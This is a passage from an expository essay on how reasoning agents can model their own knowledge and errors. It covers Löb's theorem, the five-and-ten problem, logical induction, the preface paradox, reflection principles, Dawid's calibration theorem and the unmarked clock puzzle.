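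A designer can also weaken the principles. With only arithmetic and closure, the block-stacking robot can still work out that the black block isn't on the dotted one if it knows that the dotted one is on the black one. But without some form of negative introspection, the robot can lack information about the striped block without ever concluding that it does.

A milder version keeps all the principles in Montague's or Thomason's set but applies them only to safe sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that this restores consistency if the safe sentences never generalize over what the agent knows. But Bolander points out that an operator can already express all of those sentences. Bolander instead proposes drawing a graph with an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to, and withholding the principles from sentences on a loop. In its plain form, this test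 would also exclude "Some of my beliefs are false", because that sentence refers to all of the agent's beliefs, which may include the sentence itself.

Morgenstern (1986), in *A First Order Theory of Planning, Knowledge, and Action*, kept the predicate for the sake of planning and handled N by adapting Saul Kripke's solution to the liar paradox, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. The robot can then express nearly everything a planner might want, but it can no longer assume that, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true. Ernest Davis's theory of communication, which grew out of a project with Morgenstern, treats the content of a message as a condition of the world instead of a sentence. This theory is provably consistent, but in theories of this kind an agent that knows one sentence also knows every sentence that is true in exactly the same situations.

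An agent can still be useful with any of these limitations. A parcel-delivery robot doesn't need a theory that covers all its beliefs at once. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) notes that Montague's and Thomason's results are about idealized knowledge and belief. No working robot draws every consequence of what it knows. But a self-model cannot be general, accurate and logically complete at the same time.

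### Löb's theorem

Proof gives the clearest case of self-trust, because an agent that reasons by proof can check exactly what its theory proves. Write □P for "P is provable in the agent's theory". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that, for every sentence P,

□(□P → P) → □P.

If a theory proves that P is true if P is provable in the theory, then the theory proves P. This holds for any theory that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

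The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "If L is provable, then P". Assume that the theory proves □P → P, and reason inside the theory. Suppose L is provable. Then "If L is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is the statement that L is provable. Together these make P provable, so P is true by the assumption. This shows that if L is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to L, so the theory proves L. It therefore also proves that L is provable, and from this it proves P.

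If P is the false sentence "0 = 1", then □P → P means that the theory never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that it is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More generally, a theory that proves □P → P for every sentence P proves every sentence, including false ones.

### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can lead an agent to a bad choice even when everything it proves is true. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that cares only about money can take either $5 or $10. It has its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

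The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5. If the search ends without one, it takes 10. One would expect it to take 10. But let P be the sentence "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0", and consider the following argument:

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the search is long enough to find it.
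2. The agent then takes 5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. In symbols, □P → P.
6. The argument so far relies only on the two programs, which the agent has. So the agent's theory can prove □P → P.
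7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
8. If the search runs for long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes 5.

"If I take 10, I get 0" is true in the logician's sense, because the agent doesn't take 10. The agent's mistake is using that sentence to predict what would happen if it took 10. A fallible self-model would not obviously help, since none of the agent's beliefs here are false. The agent lacks a correct answer about what would follow from an action it won't take, and giving such answers is part of what a world model is for.

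An agent that uses probabilities can have the same difficulty. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the 10 is the probability of both together, divided by the probability that it takes the 10. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent treats the two actions differently, because it takes 10 by default and takes 5 only if it finds a proof. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and take whichever action the proof showed to be better. In the simple case this agent takes the 10, since a very short proof shows that each action pays its face value. But if someone rewrites the world's program to be harder to predict without changing what it does, straightforward proofs get longer but misleading ones don't necessarily, so the agent may find a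 misleading proof first.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the 10 dollars may think she would have to be blind to take the 5. This prediction is odd but harmless, because it still makes taking the 5 look worse. The formal agent's odd prediction makes the better option look worse, so the agent never tries it.

### Uncertainty and forced exploration

An agent can know its program perfectly and still be unsure about its hardware. A little uncertainty of this kind removes the division by zero, but the resulting answer may be no better. Suppose a robot is sure that it will take the 5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that a damaged robot would drop the money nine times out of ten. Its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar, so it takes the 5. That is the correct average for a robot that takes the 10 only when damaged,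 but the wrong figure for a working robot to use in deciding what to do. Proof-based agents gain little from uncertainty either. If an agent is 95% certain that it faces the original problem, the misleading proof can still work for that case.

Forced exploration, also called epsilon-exploration, makes the agent take each action with some small probability, whatever it thinks of the action. An agent that normally takes the 5 but is forced to take the 10 in 1% of rounds will take the 10 about ten times in 1,000 rounds. It receives 10 dollars each time, so it can learn from experience what the 10 is worth.

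This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule by which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one. The method also requires many similar rounds, so a robot can't use it to learn about a disabling lever that it can pull only once. And it assumes that the agent can learn the truth from those rounds, which is doubtful if its hypothesis class leaves the truth out.

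An agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration even after many rounds. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A theft that results from a rare random choice may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or thinks a one-off anomaly doesn't deserve punishment. The agent would then learn that theft is profitable. But if its program made it steal regularly, the interviewer would see this and not hire it. Exploration shows the results of an unpredictable action, which may differ from the results of the same action when others can predict it.

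### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is right

Löb's theorem also affects agents that plan to replace or improve themselves. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only if its theory T proves that the action will achieve its goal. Before building a successor that uses the same theory and rule, perhaps on a faster computer, the agent must therefore prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal.

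As the agent knows, its successor will open a valve, for example, only if T proves that doing so achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from the existence of such a proof that opening the valve does achieve the goal. This inference has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T already proves P, so the agent would have to check every possible action itself in advance. That defeats the purpose of building a successor to handle situations the agent hasn't thought about. The same obstacle applies if the successor is the agent itself tomorrow.

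The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉. But if it replaces itself in this way every night, it reaches T after 100 nights and can approve no further replacement of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, though they thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Demski and Garrabrant describe the obstacle more broadly, as an obstacle to consistently trusting any reasoning system more powerful than one's own.

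The theorem does not give such an agent a fallible self-model. A consistent agent of this kind can't rule out that its theory proves something false, so in a weak sense it leaves room for its own error, but this is true even if its theory is sound. The theorem provides no evidence that the agent is wrong, no probability of error and no indication of where an error might be.

### Logical induction

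An agent can trust its later reasoning without proving that the reasoning is correct. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns credences to mathematical sentences before it has proofs of them, and revises those credences each day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner's credences to prices. A credence of 0.7 in a sentence means that the reasoner will buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition. For example, if no fast strategy can find a pattern in some remote decimal digits of π, the reasoner's credence that a given one of them is a 7 approaches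 0.1 long before it can calculate the digit.

A logical inductor also becomes increasingly accurate about its own current credences, and it handles a relative of N without contradiction. The relative is a sentence for each day, "My credence in this sentence today is below 0.5", which works like Dawid's contrarian. The inductor's credences in these sentences approach 0.5. A trader who could react to the slightest difference from 0.5 would profit, but the condition covers only traders whose bets vary continuously with the price. Continuity makes a stable answer possible here, as it does for forecasts that influence events.

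The self-trust property replaces □P → P with a statement about credences. Roughly, the inductor's credence in P today, given that its credence in P will be above p on some later day, is at least about p. For example, given that it will be more than 90% sure of P next year, it is at least about 90% sure of P now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a high credence isn't a proof. The inductor also comes closer to having a fallible self-model than the proof-based agents do, since it has credences about its own credences, expects them to change, and allows for their being wrong.

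The guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the inductor may take to reach a given accuracy, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The self-trust property also assumes that the later credences come from the same process running properly. The robot whose map may revert overnight to a backup from before the bridge closed can't assume this, so it shouldn't think the bridge is open even supposing that tomorrow's map will mark it as open.

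Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent how to act. Demski and Garrabrant note that the five-and-ten problem can still arise for agents that don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. An inductor may have little basis for its credences about the results of an action it almost never takes, so it would still need something like forced exploration.

### Perlis's zookeeper

Most agents have to act on plain conclusions, some of which turn out to be false. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986), Perlis studied agents that reason by default, adopting a conclusion because nothing they know rules it out. Such an agent concludes that Tweety can fly when told that Tweety is a bird. If it then learns that Tweety is an ostrich, it has to withdraw the conclusion.

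Perlis argues that a sensible agent of this kind would also be "Socratic", meaning that it believes some of its default conclusions are false, and "recollective", meaning that it can list the default conclusions it has drawn and say which it still holds. Perlis proves that no agent with both features is consistent. Perlis's example is a zookeeper with written records of 1,000 birds. He believes of each bird that it can fly, so he keeps every cage shut. But he also believes that some of the birds are ill and can't fly, so he worries when the vet is late. This is a form of the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in their book but also believes that the book contains a mistake.

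The contradiction depends on the list. If an agent has just three beliefs: α, β, and the belief that some of its beliefs are false, it can't derive a contradiction unless it also believes that these are its only beliefs, which would be a fourth. So believing that some of its beliefs are false is consistent by itself. For an agent that can talk about all of its beliefs, the opposite claim, that they are all true, is riskier. Perlis points out that this claim often leads to inconsistency if the agent can also infer that it believes whatever it has concluded.

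One reply is that the zookeeper needs to believe only that each bird can probably fly, which is compatible with believing that some can't. In answer, Perlis defines an agent's beliefs as whatever it is willing to use as a step in planning. By this definition, someone who makes no allowance for his car being gone believes that it is where he parked it, even if he would admit on reflection that he isn't certain. If he checks the bus times in case it's gone, he believes only that it is probably there. The reply therefore works for agents that carry probabilities through all their planning, but Perlis's problem remains for agents that drop the "probably" from their conclusions to keep planning manageable.

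In standard logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so the zookeeper could prove that he should open all the cages. He avoids this by refusing to join his 1,000 beliefs into the single belief that all the birds can fly. Perlis calls him "quasi-consistent", because his beliefs imply a contradiction but don't include both a sentence and its negation. He can notice the contradiction, take it as a sign that one of his conclusions is wrong, and treat those conclusions as tentative until he can check them. To do this, he needs a record of where each conclusion came from. His safety depends on giving up closure, which means he doesn't draw every conclusion that his beliefs support.

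Later work turned this into rules for reasoning over time. In the step-by-step logic of *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, an agent doesn't believe all the consequences of its beliefs at once. It derives some at each step, so it can reach a contradiction at one step and resolve it at a later one. *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, by Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, describes a successor called active logic, which has rules for which beliefs carry over from one moment to the next. If a belief and its negation appear together, the agent can stop relying on both while it looks for the error. In *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense*, Perlis calls full consistency an implausible luxury for an agent in a complex and changing world. The drawback is that an agent may act on a false conclusion before it notices the conflict.

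Noticing a contradiction also doesn't show an agent which belief to give up. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) illustrates this with two players who each receive a natural number and learn that the numbers are consecutive. Player a has 1 and player b has 2. Player a was taught that the natural numbers start at 1 and b that they start at 0, but neither knows about this difference. Player a announces at once that he knows b's number. This seems impossible to b, because if a had 1 he should hesitate between 0 and 2, and if he had 3, between 2 and 4.

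In a standard model, b's beliefs are now inconsistent, and a fault-tolerant computer system in b's position would often treat itself or the other player as completely unreliable. A person might instead suspect her own starting assumptions, realize that a might not count 0, and work out that he has 1. Cignarale and Kuznets give agents a formal operation for this kind of repair, but they describe choosing the repair as highly non-deterministic. b can tell from the contradiction that something she assumed is wrong, but she still has to think of the right alternative.

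## Whether a coherent agent can believe that it is mistaken

Perlis's zookeeper contradicts himself because he treats each of his conclusions as simply true. An agent that attaches a credence to each conclusion avoids this contradiction and can doubt much of what it thinks. But if the agent is coherent, meaning that its credences obey the laws of probability, those laws limit what it can think about its own errors. The limits are tightest for an agent that knows exactly what its credences are.

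### A book with a mistake in it

The preface paradox, which the zookeeper illustrates, is older than Perlis's work. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. He has learned from experience, yet his beliefs can't all be true.

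Suppose the book makes 100 independent statements and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. His credence that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. His credence that the book contains at least one mistake is therefore about 0.63, though he has no idea where it is. These credences are coherent.

The figure of 0.37 depends on the statements being independent. If all 100 rest on one measurement, and so are true or false together, the author's credence that the book has no mistakes is 0.99. If any one mistake would rule out all the others, that credence is 0, and he is certain that there is exactly one mistake. The expected number of mistakes is 1 in all three cases. To know how likely he is to be wrong somewhere, the author has to know how his possible errors are related as well as how likely each one is.

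In 1965, Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so the author would have to change some of them to have a rational set. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, draws the lesson that joining uncertain conclusions into one is unreliable. Each additional statement slightly lowers the author's credence in the combination, which falls below one half by the 69th statement.

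### Moore's paradox and anti-expertise

The author doubts his book without doubting any particular statement in it. Doubting one belief while holding it is harder. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although it may well be true. If the speaker came to believe the whole sentence, she would believe that it was raining, and the second half would be false. Roy Sorensen calls such a statement a blindspot, because it can be true, but not while the person it is about believes it.

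In a worse case, a person's opinion is wrong whatever it is. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, discusses an example from Earl Conee. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. Someone puts the device on her head. If she believes her brain is in that state, it isn't, and if she doesn't believe it, it is. Conee thought she should suspend judgment. Sorensen objected that she could then infer from her lack of belief that her brain was in the state, and that a rational person would not refuse so simple an inference. He thought she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however good its record.

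Credences let us say exactly how much self-doubt of this kind is coherent. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, proved limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a subject. A simple case shows why. Suppose an agent has credence x in a statement p, where x is above one half, and is certain that it does. The agent is "on the wrong side" about p if its credence is above one half and p is false, or below one half and p is true.

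1. The agent is certain that its credence is above one half, so it gives no probability to the second way of being on the wrong side.
2. For the same reason, it gives the first way the same probability as it gives to p being false.
3. Its credence that p is false is 1 − x, because its credences in p and in the negation of p must sum to 1.
4. So it can give at most 1 − x, and in fact gives exactly 1 − x, to being on the wrong side. This is less than one half.

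An agent that is 75% sure a door is shut must be 25% sure that its belief is wrong. It can't raise that figure out of modesty. Nor can it expect to be wrong about most of a set of questions, because it can't consider any one of its answers more likely to be wrong than right.

The same holds for other measures of error. Christensen (2007) reports in *Epistemic Self-Respect* that Egan and Elga used the Brier score, the average squared distance between a person's credences and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. An agent certain that its credence is x expects a squared distance of x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x) and is never more than 0.25. Someone who gave 0.5 to everything would score exactly 0.25, so the agent can't expect to do worse than a person with no opinions.

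These limits partly support Sorensen's advice about the device. Suppose the neurologist is certain of her credence in the statement about her brain. If that credence is one half or more, the statement is false if the device works, so her credence that the device works can't exceed her credence that the statement is false, which is at most one half. If her credence in the statement is below one half, the statement is true if the device works, so her credence that the device works can't exceed her credence in the statement. Either way, she can't coherently be more than 50% sure that the device works on her. Sorensen likewise allows evidence to make her more confident that the device works, as long as she stops short of believing that it does.

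Still, it is odd to refuse to believe in the device, since that means rejecting good evidence only because accepting it would be awkward. Raleigh argues that a person cannot always escape this way, because she can sometimes deduce that she is in such a position without any evidence about devices. The example is the thought that she is not in her present total state of mind, where that state includes whatever she thinks about this very question.

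### What to do with bad news about oneself

An agent that learns it is badly mistaken can ordinarily change its mind. Egan and Elga distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable (it doesn't track the truth well) from learning that it is anti-reliable (it tends to be wrong). They argue that the two call for very different responses.

The parcel robot began with a credence of 0.4 that the door was shut, and a red reading from its camera raised that to 0.75. If the robot then learns that the camera was reporting colours at random, it should return to 0.4. If it learns that someone had swapped the wires for red and green, it should treat the reading as green and lower its credence to about 0.08. If it thinks the camera was equally likely to have been reporting at random or working normally, and the reading itself doesn't help it tell which, it should settle at 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575.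 In each case the robot's doubt about its camera leads to a new credence about the door, and the usual limit then applies to that credence.

Christensen recounts a similar example from Egan and Elga. A geologist reads the record of a certain Professor Z and concludes that Z's geological beliefs are highly inaccurate. Then she learns that she is Professor Z. While she thought Z was someone else, she could distrust Z's opinions without revising her own. Now she has evidence against her own opinions, so she should revise them until she no longer thinks they are likely to be wrong.

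This advice is hard to follow. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can sometimes be more rational for counting themselves as anti-experts. A plausible case is a walker who always feels sure which way the station is, has learned that the feeling is usually wrong, and can't get rid of it. She would do well to go the other way. The proof allows for her case, but it implies that her credences are incoherent or that she doesn't know exactly what they are. Either may be better than trusting the feeling.

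### Trusting one's later credences

The limit on self-doubt applies to an agent's present credences. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational agent must also trust its future ones. Write P₀ for the agent's credences now and P₁ for its credences at some later time. The reflection principle requires that, for any statement A,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = n) = n.

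That is, the agent should now have a credence of n in A, supposing that it will later have a credence of n in A. People treat a trusted weather forecaster this way when they adopt whatever probability of rain she gives.

The parcel robot satisfies the principle as long as it trusts its camera and its own calculations. Before the reading, it assigns probability 0.48 to ending up 0.75 confident that the door is shut, and probability 0.52 to ending up about 0.08 confident. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4, its current credence. If it expected its credence to rise on average, it would already have a reason to raise it.

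van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a more general version that also covers vague opinions, by which an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may come to have. Imagine a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain in the evening, although his own procedures guarantee that the figure in the morning will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. Anyone who sees this will think that the evening forecast is defective. A gambler could also exploit it, by selling the forecaster for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and buying it back in the morning for less than 20 cents. Van Fraassen had earlier relied on arguments from such bets, but came to think them a poor basis for the principle.

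The principle fails when the agent has reason to expect its later credences to be worse than its present ones. Christensen gives the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. A woman who knows she will take it tomorrow should not now think that she will be able to fly, even supposing that she will be sure of it tomorrow. The principle also fails in cases of memory loss, as William Talbott pointed out. Someone who had eggs for breakfast today will be only moderately confident of this in a year, but that is no reason to be less confident now. The robot that may lose its record of the closed bridge overnight is in the same position. The breakfast example also violates the weaker principle, because today's credence is higher than any the person expects to have in a year.

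Van Fraassen connects the principle with his view that stating a credence is more like making a commitment than describing oneself. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) calls this view voluntarism and contrasts it with descriptivism, on which such a statement only reports a state of mind. If a credence is a commitment, one that its owner expects to disown does look defective, like a promise that the speaker says he will break. But the woman who will take the drug is predicting what she will believe tomorrow, not committing herself to it, and her prediction may well be right.

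According to Spohn (2023), it is well known that the principle holds only under restrictions. Roughly, the agent has to be sure that it will forget nothing relevant and will respond properly to what it learns. An agent that isn't sure of this can violate the principle and still be coherent, because the laws of probability apply to P₀ and P₁ separately. The thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* describes such violations as self-doubt, not incoherence. An agent can therefore represent its later model as wrong to any degree that its evidence supports, but it can't do this for its present model if it knows its own credences.

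### The forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

An agent might accept that it can't think itself probably wrong about any one question and still suspect that its credences are generally too high or too low. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that coherence severely restricts this suspicion too. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability each day for some event on the next day, and learns each outcome before forecasting again. An inspector chooses which days to check, using any rule that settles each day's inclusion before that day's outcome is known. If the rule picks out infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the difference between the proportion of those days on which the event happens and his average forecast for them will approach zero.

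The proof treats the forecaster's errors like winnings in a game. Each day's error is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. Given the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected error is zero every day, whatever has happened before, because otherwise he would have made a different forecast. He therefore regards the sequence of errors as a fair game, in which the average winnings per round tend to zero. Over the first 100 days on which he forecasts 0.7, he must give a probability of only about 2 in 100,000 to the event happening 50 times or fewer.

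The theorem describes what the forecaster must believe about himself, and it holds however bad his forecasts are. Dawid thought this counted against coherence as an ideal. Forecasters are often miscalibrated in practice, and no realistic forecaster would be certain that he is well calibrated. Cromwell's rule forbids giving probability zero to anything possible. Dawid would allow exceptions for events that one can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board, but miscalibration can't be safely ignored.

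Dawid also argued that a coherent forecaster can't correct his forecasts to match his record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days for which he forecast 30%. If he arrives at 30% again and lowers it to 20%, he is giving two different probabilities on the same information, because he already knew his record when he arrived at 30%. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as he would treat a computer program's, and replace them if they fail badly, even though doing so is incoherent.

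Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem and did not find it unreasonable. To have the credences that the theorem assumes, a forecaster must have settled in advance how he would respond to every possible sequence of data, including a run of bad forecasts and every future discovery in meteorology, and he must never forget anything. He would already have allowed for his record, leaving nothing to correct. Kadane thought it reasonable for such a forecaster to expect to learn, in the infinitely distant future, everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. He also stressed that nobody could write down such credences. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it makes the theorem less relevant to any real agent, which will have to revise responses that it settled badly or never settled.

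Dawid had left open whether a coherent forecaster could be immune to miscalibration by always taking his own record into account. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. Dawid's contrarian helps show why. The event always happens on days when the forecast is below one half, and never happens on the other days. An inspector can check the two groups of days separately. At least one group is infinite, and the forecaster is miscalibrated on it. So every coherent forecaster would be miscalibrated in some possible worlds, but has to be certain that he isn't in one of them.

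The forecaster's certainty also depends on learning the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without this feedback, a coherent person may expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose a woman answers 100 quiz questions. She thinks she is equally likely to know the subject well and get about 90% right, or to know it badly and get about 50% right. Her credence in each answer is the average, 0.7, but she is almost sure that she won't get close to 70% right. If she learned the result after each question, her credence in the next answer would soon move towards 0.9 or 0.5, and she would expect to be calibrated in the long run. A coherent agent can therefore have substantial doubt about a whole set of its present credences, provided that the doubt concerns how the possible errors are related.

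### Belot's charge of arrogance

Dawid's theorem is one of a family of results that say coherent agents must be certain of their own eventual success. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) argued that such results are a problem for the view that rational agents are coherent and learn by Bayes' law, because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). These results concern an agent that observes an endless sequence of data and has a credence in some hypothesis about the whole sequence. The agent must be certain that its credence will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. It must therefore give probability zero to the set of sequences for which its credence fails to do this, which *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* calls the failure set.

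The failure set may still be large in other ways. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s forever, and the hypothesis is that the 1s will eventually stop. An agent gives half its credence to this hypothesis, with some for each sequence in which the 1s stop, and half to the digits being tosses of a fair coin. A long enough run of 0s makes the agent nearly certain that the 1s have stopped, and a long enough mixture of 0s and 1s makes it nearly certain that they haven't. Someone who knew the agent's program could alternate such runs and mixtures forever, and the agent's credence would never settle. The alternation can begin after any initial sequence of digits, so the agent can never rule it out by observation, yet the agent must be certain that it won't happen. According to *Pride and Probability*, Belot's complaint is that such agents can't acknowledge that, for some problems, failure is the typical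 outcome of inquiry.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument works only against people who require countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule forbids a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has probability zero, because the zeros add up to zero and some number has to win. Some Bayesians think such a lottery makes sense and require only that probabilities add up for finite lists. Elga says these Bayesians can count even extreme humility about reaching the truth as rational.

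Elga's reply allows the agent to be humble but gives it no particular reason to be. It also may not help with Dawid's theorem, since Dawid believed that dropping countable additivity would not change his general conclusion. A more basic reason to think that Belot and Dawid have identified a real limitation is that the agent's certainty covers only the possibilities its own credences allow for. In the extreme case of out-of-class error, the truth is not one of them. Unlike the agent, an observer who knows this can assign a substantial probability to the agent's failure.

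### Agents unsure of their own credences

The limit of 1 − x assumes that the agent is certain of its own credence in p. Christensen argues that even an ideally rational agent would not have this certainty. Agents can make mistakes about their credences, so to be certain, an agent would need evidence that it never makes such mistakes, and no evidence would justify being absolutely certain of that.

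Many philosophers had accepted a version of the reflection principle for a single moment, on which P(A | P(A) = n) = n. An agent that is certain and correct about its own credences must satisfy it, because supposing that its credence in A is n tells it nothing new. But Christensen gives a counterexample for people who are less certain of their own credences. Suppose psychologists tell a man that most people in his culture, including those who sincerely deny it, have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. He thinks it very unlikely that he has this credence, but he can't rule it out. Supposing that he does have it, his credence that he is the Messiah should still be far lower than 0.0001, because far more people would have that credence than could be the Messiah.

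It is much harder to coherently doubt a credence that one probably has than one that, like this man's, one probably doesn't have. In another of Christensen's examples, a man planning a walk in London thinks he is too optimistic about the weather. He is 90% sure that his credence in sunshine is 0.8, and it is. Supposing that it is 0.8, he thinks the chance of sunshine is 0.6. To be coherent, his credence in sunshine must be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and at most 0.1 more than that, or 0.64, so his credence of 0.8 is incoherent. He could coherently distrust his credence more if he were less sure what it was. If he were only 50% sure that it was 0.8, the permitted range would run from 0.3 to 0.8, which just includes his actual credence.

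Christensen doesn't think this gives people a special obligation to respect their own beliefs. If a man's wife happens to have nearly the same credences as he does, and he is confident and right about what hers are, he must respect hers in the same way to be coherent. He has to do so because her credence, like his own, is evidence he must take into account.

### The unmarked clock

In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) tests a principle about rational belief with another case of self-doubt, a puzzle by Timothy Williamson. Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. Suppose Chloe knows that, whatever minute the hand is at, the rational response to what she sees is to divide her credence equally among that minute and the two next to it. The hand is in fact at 20, so she has a credence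 of one third in each of 19, 20 and 21. Her credence that the hand is at an odd minute is therefore two thirds.

She can also work out the rational credence in "odd" for each of the three cases. If the hand were at 19, for example, the rational credence would be one third in each of 18, 19 and 20, and therefore one third in "odd", since only 19 is odd.

| Where the hand may be | Rational credence in "odd" | Is the minute odd? |
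|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 20 | 2/3 | No |
| 21 | 1/3 | Yes |

The principle of Rational Reflection requires Chloe to have a credence of n in a statement, supposing that n is the rational credence in it. But if the rational credence in "odd" is two thirds, the hand must be at 20, so on that supposition her credence in "odd" should be 0. She therefore can't satisfy the principle if she is as modest as the case requires.

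Suppose Chloe always has the rational credences and knows that she does, but can't tell exactly what they are. In every row of the table, the rational credence is on the wrong side about whether the minute is odd, so she is certain that she is on the wrong side. Her credences are still coherent. In general, if an agent has credence x in p, where x is above one half, and credence q that its own credence in p is above one half, then its credence that it is on the wrong side can be at most (1 − x) + (1 − q). The first term is the probability it gives to p being false, and the second is the probability it gives to its own credence in p not being above one half. For Chloe, x is 2/3 and q is 1/3, so the limit is 1, and she reaches it.

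A coherent agent can be certain that it is mistaken about a particular question, but only if it doesn't know which mistake it is making. If Chloe learned that her credence in "odd" was two thirds, she could infer that the hand was at 20 and that the minute was even, and she would correct her belief. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents are subject to random errors but not to systematic ones, and that the puzzle leaves out this difference. An error that goes the wrong way in every case does look systematic, but Chloe could correct it only if she knew what her credence was, and she doesn't. The objection therefore seems stronger against treating Chloe as ideal than against the weaker claim that a coherent agent could be in her position.

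Elga's solution is to change the principle. If R is a possible set of rational credences, New Rational Reflection requires that

P(A | R is rational) = R(A | R is rational).

In other words, Chloe should ask what someone with those credences would think after also learning that they were the rational ones. Someone with the credences that are rational when the hand is at 20 would then give "odd" a probability of 0. Chloe gives it the same probability on the supposition that those credences are rational, so she can satisfy this principle and remain modest.

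### When to defer to an uncertain expert

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deference Done Better* that principles of the new kind are too weak. They count as experts both other people and one's own later or better-informed self. If an expert isn't certain that she deserves deference, the original style of reflection principle leads to inconsistency, while the new style allows a person to defer to someone he regards as an anti-expert. The clock illustrates the second problem. Chloe satisfies New Rational Reflection, but if she used the rational credences to make even-money bets on whether the minute was odd, she would lose every time.

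Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions rather than one's own. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.8 before every wet day and 0.2 before every dry day. She knows this pattern but can't tell exactly how confident she is, so before a wet day she gives a probability of 0.2 to her own credence being 0.2. A listener who starts at 0.5 and learns that her credence is 0.8 should become certain of rain, which violates the original principle that he should adopt her credence of 0.8. He would still do better to let her choose his bets on rain than to choose them himself, because she always gives the higher probability to the weather that occurs. On this account, an agent can have good reason to act on credences it considers imperfect, including its own, if it expects them to lead to better decisions than the alternatives.

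### What self-doubt adds to a world model

For an agent that knows its own credences, these results make one part of a fallible self-model redundant, namely a separate estimate of the probability that it is mistaken. After the red reading, the parcel robot gave a probability of 0.25 to the door being open while its map marked it shut. If the robot is certain of what its map shows, this is just its credence that the door is open, so it couldn't raise one without raising the other. Likewise, the author's 0.63 follows from his credences in the statements and in how they are related.

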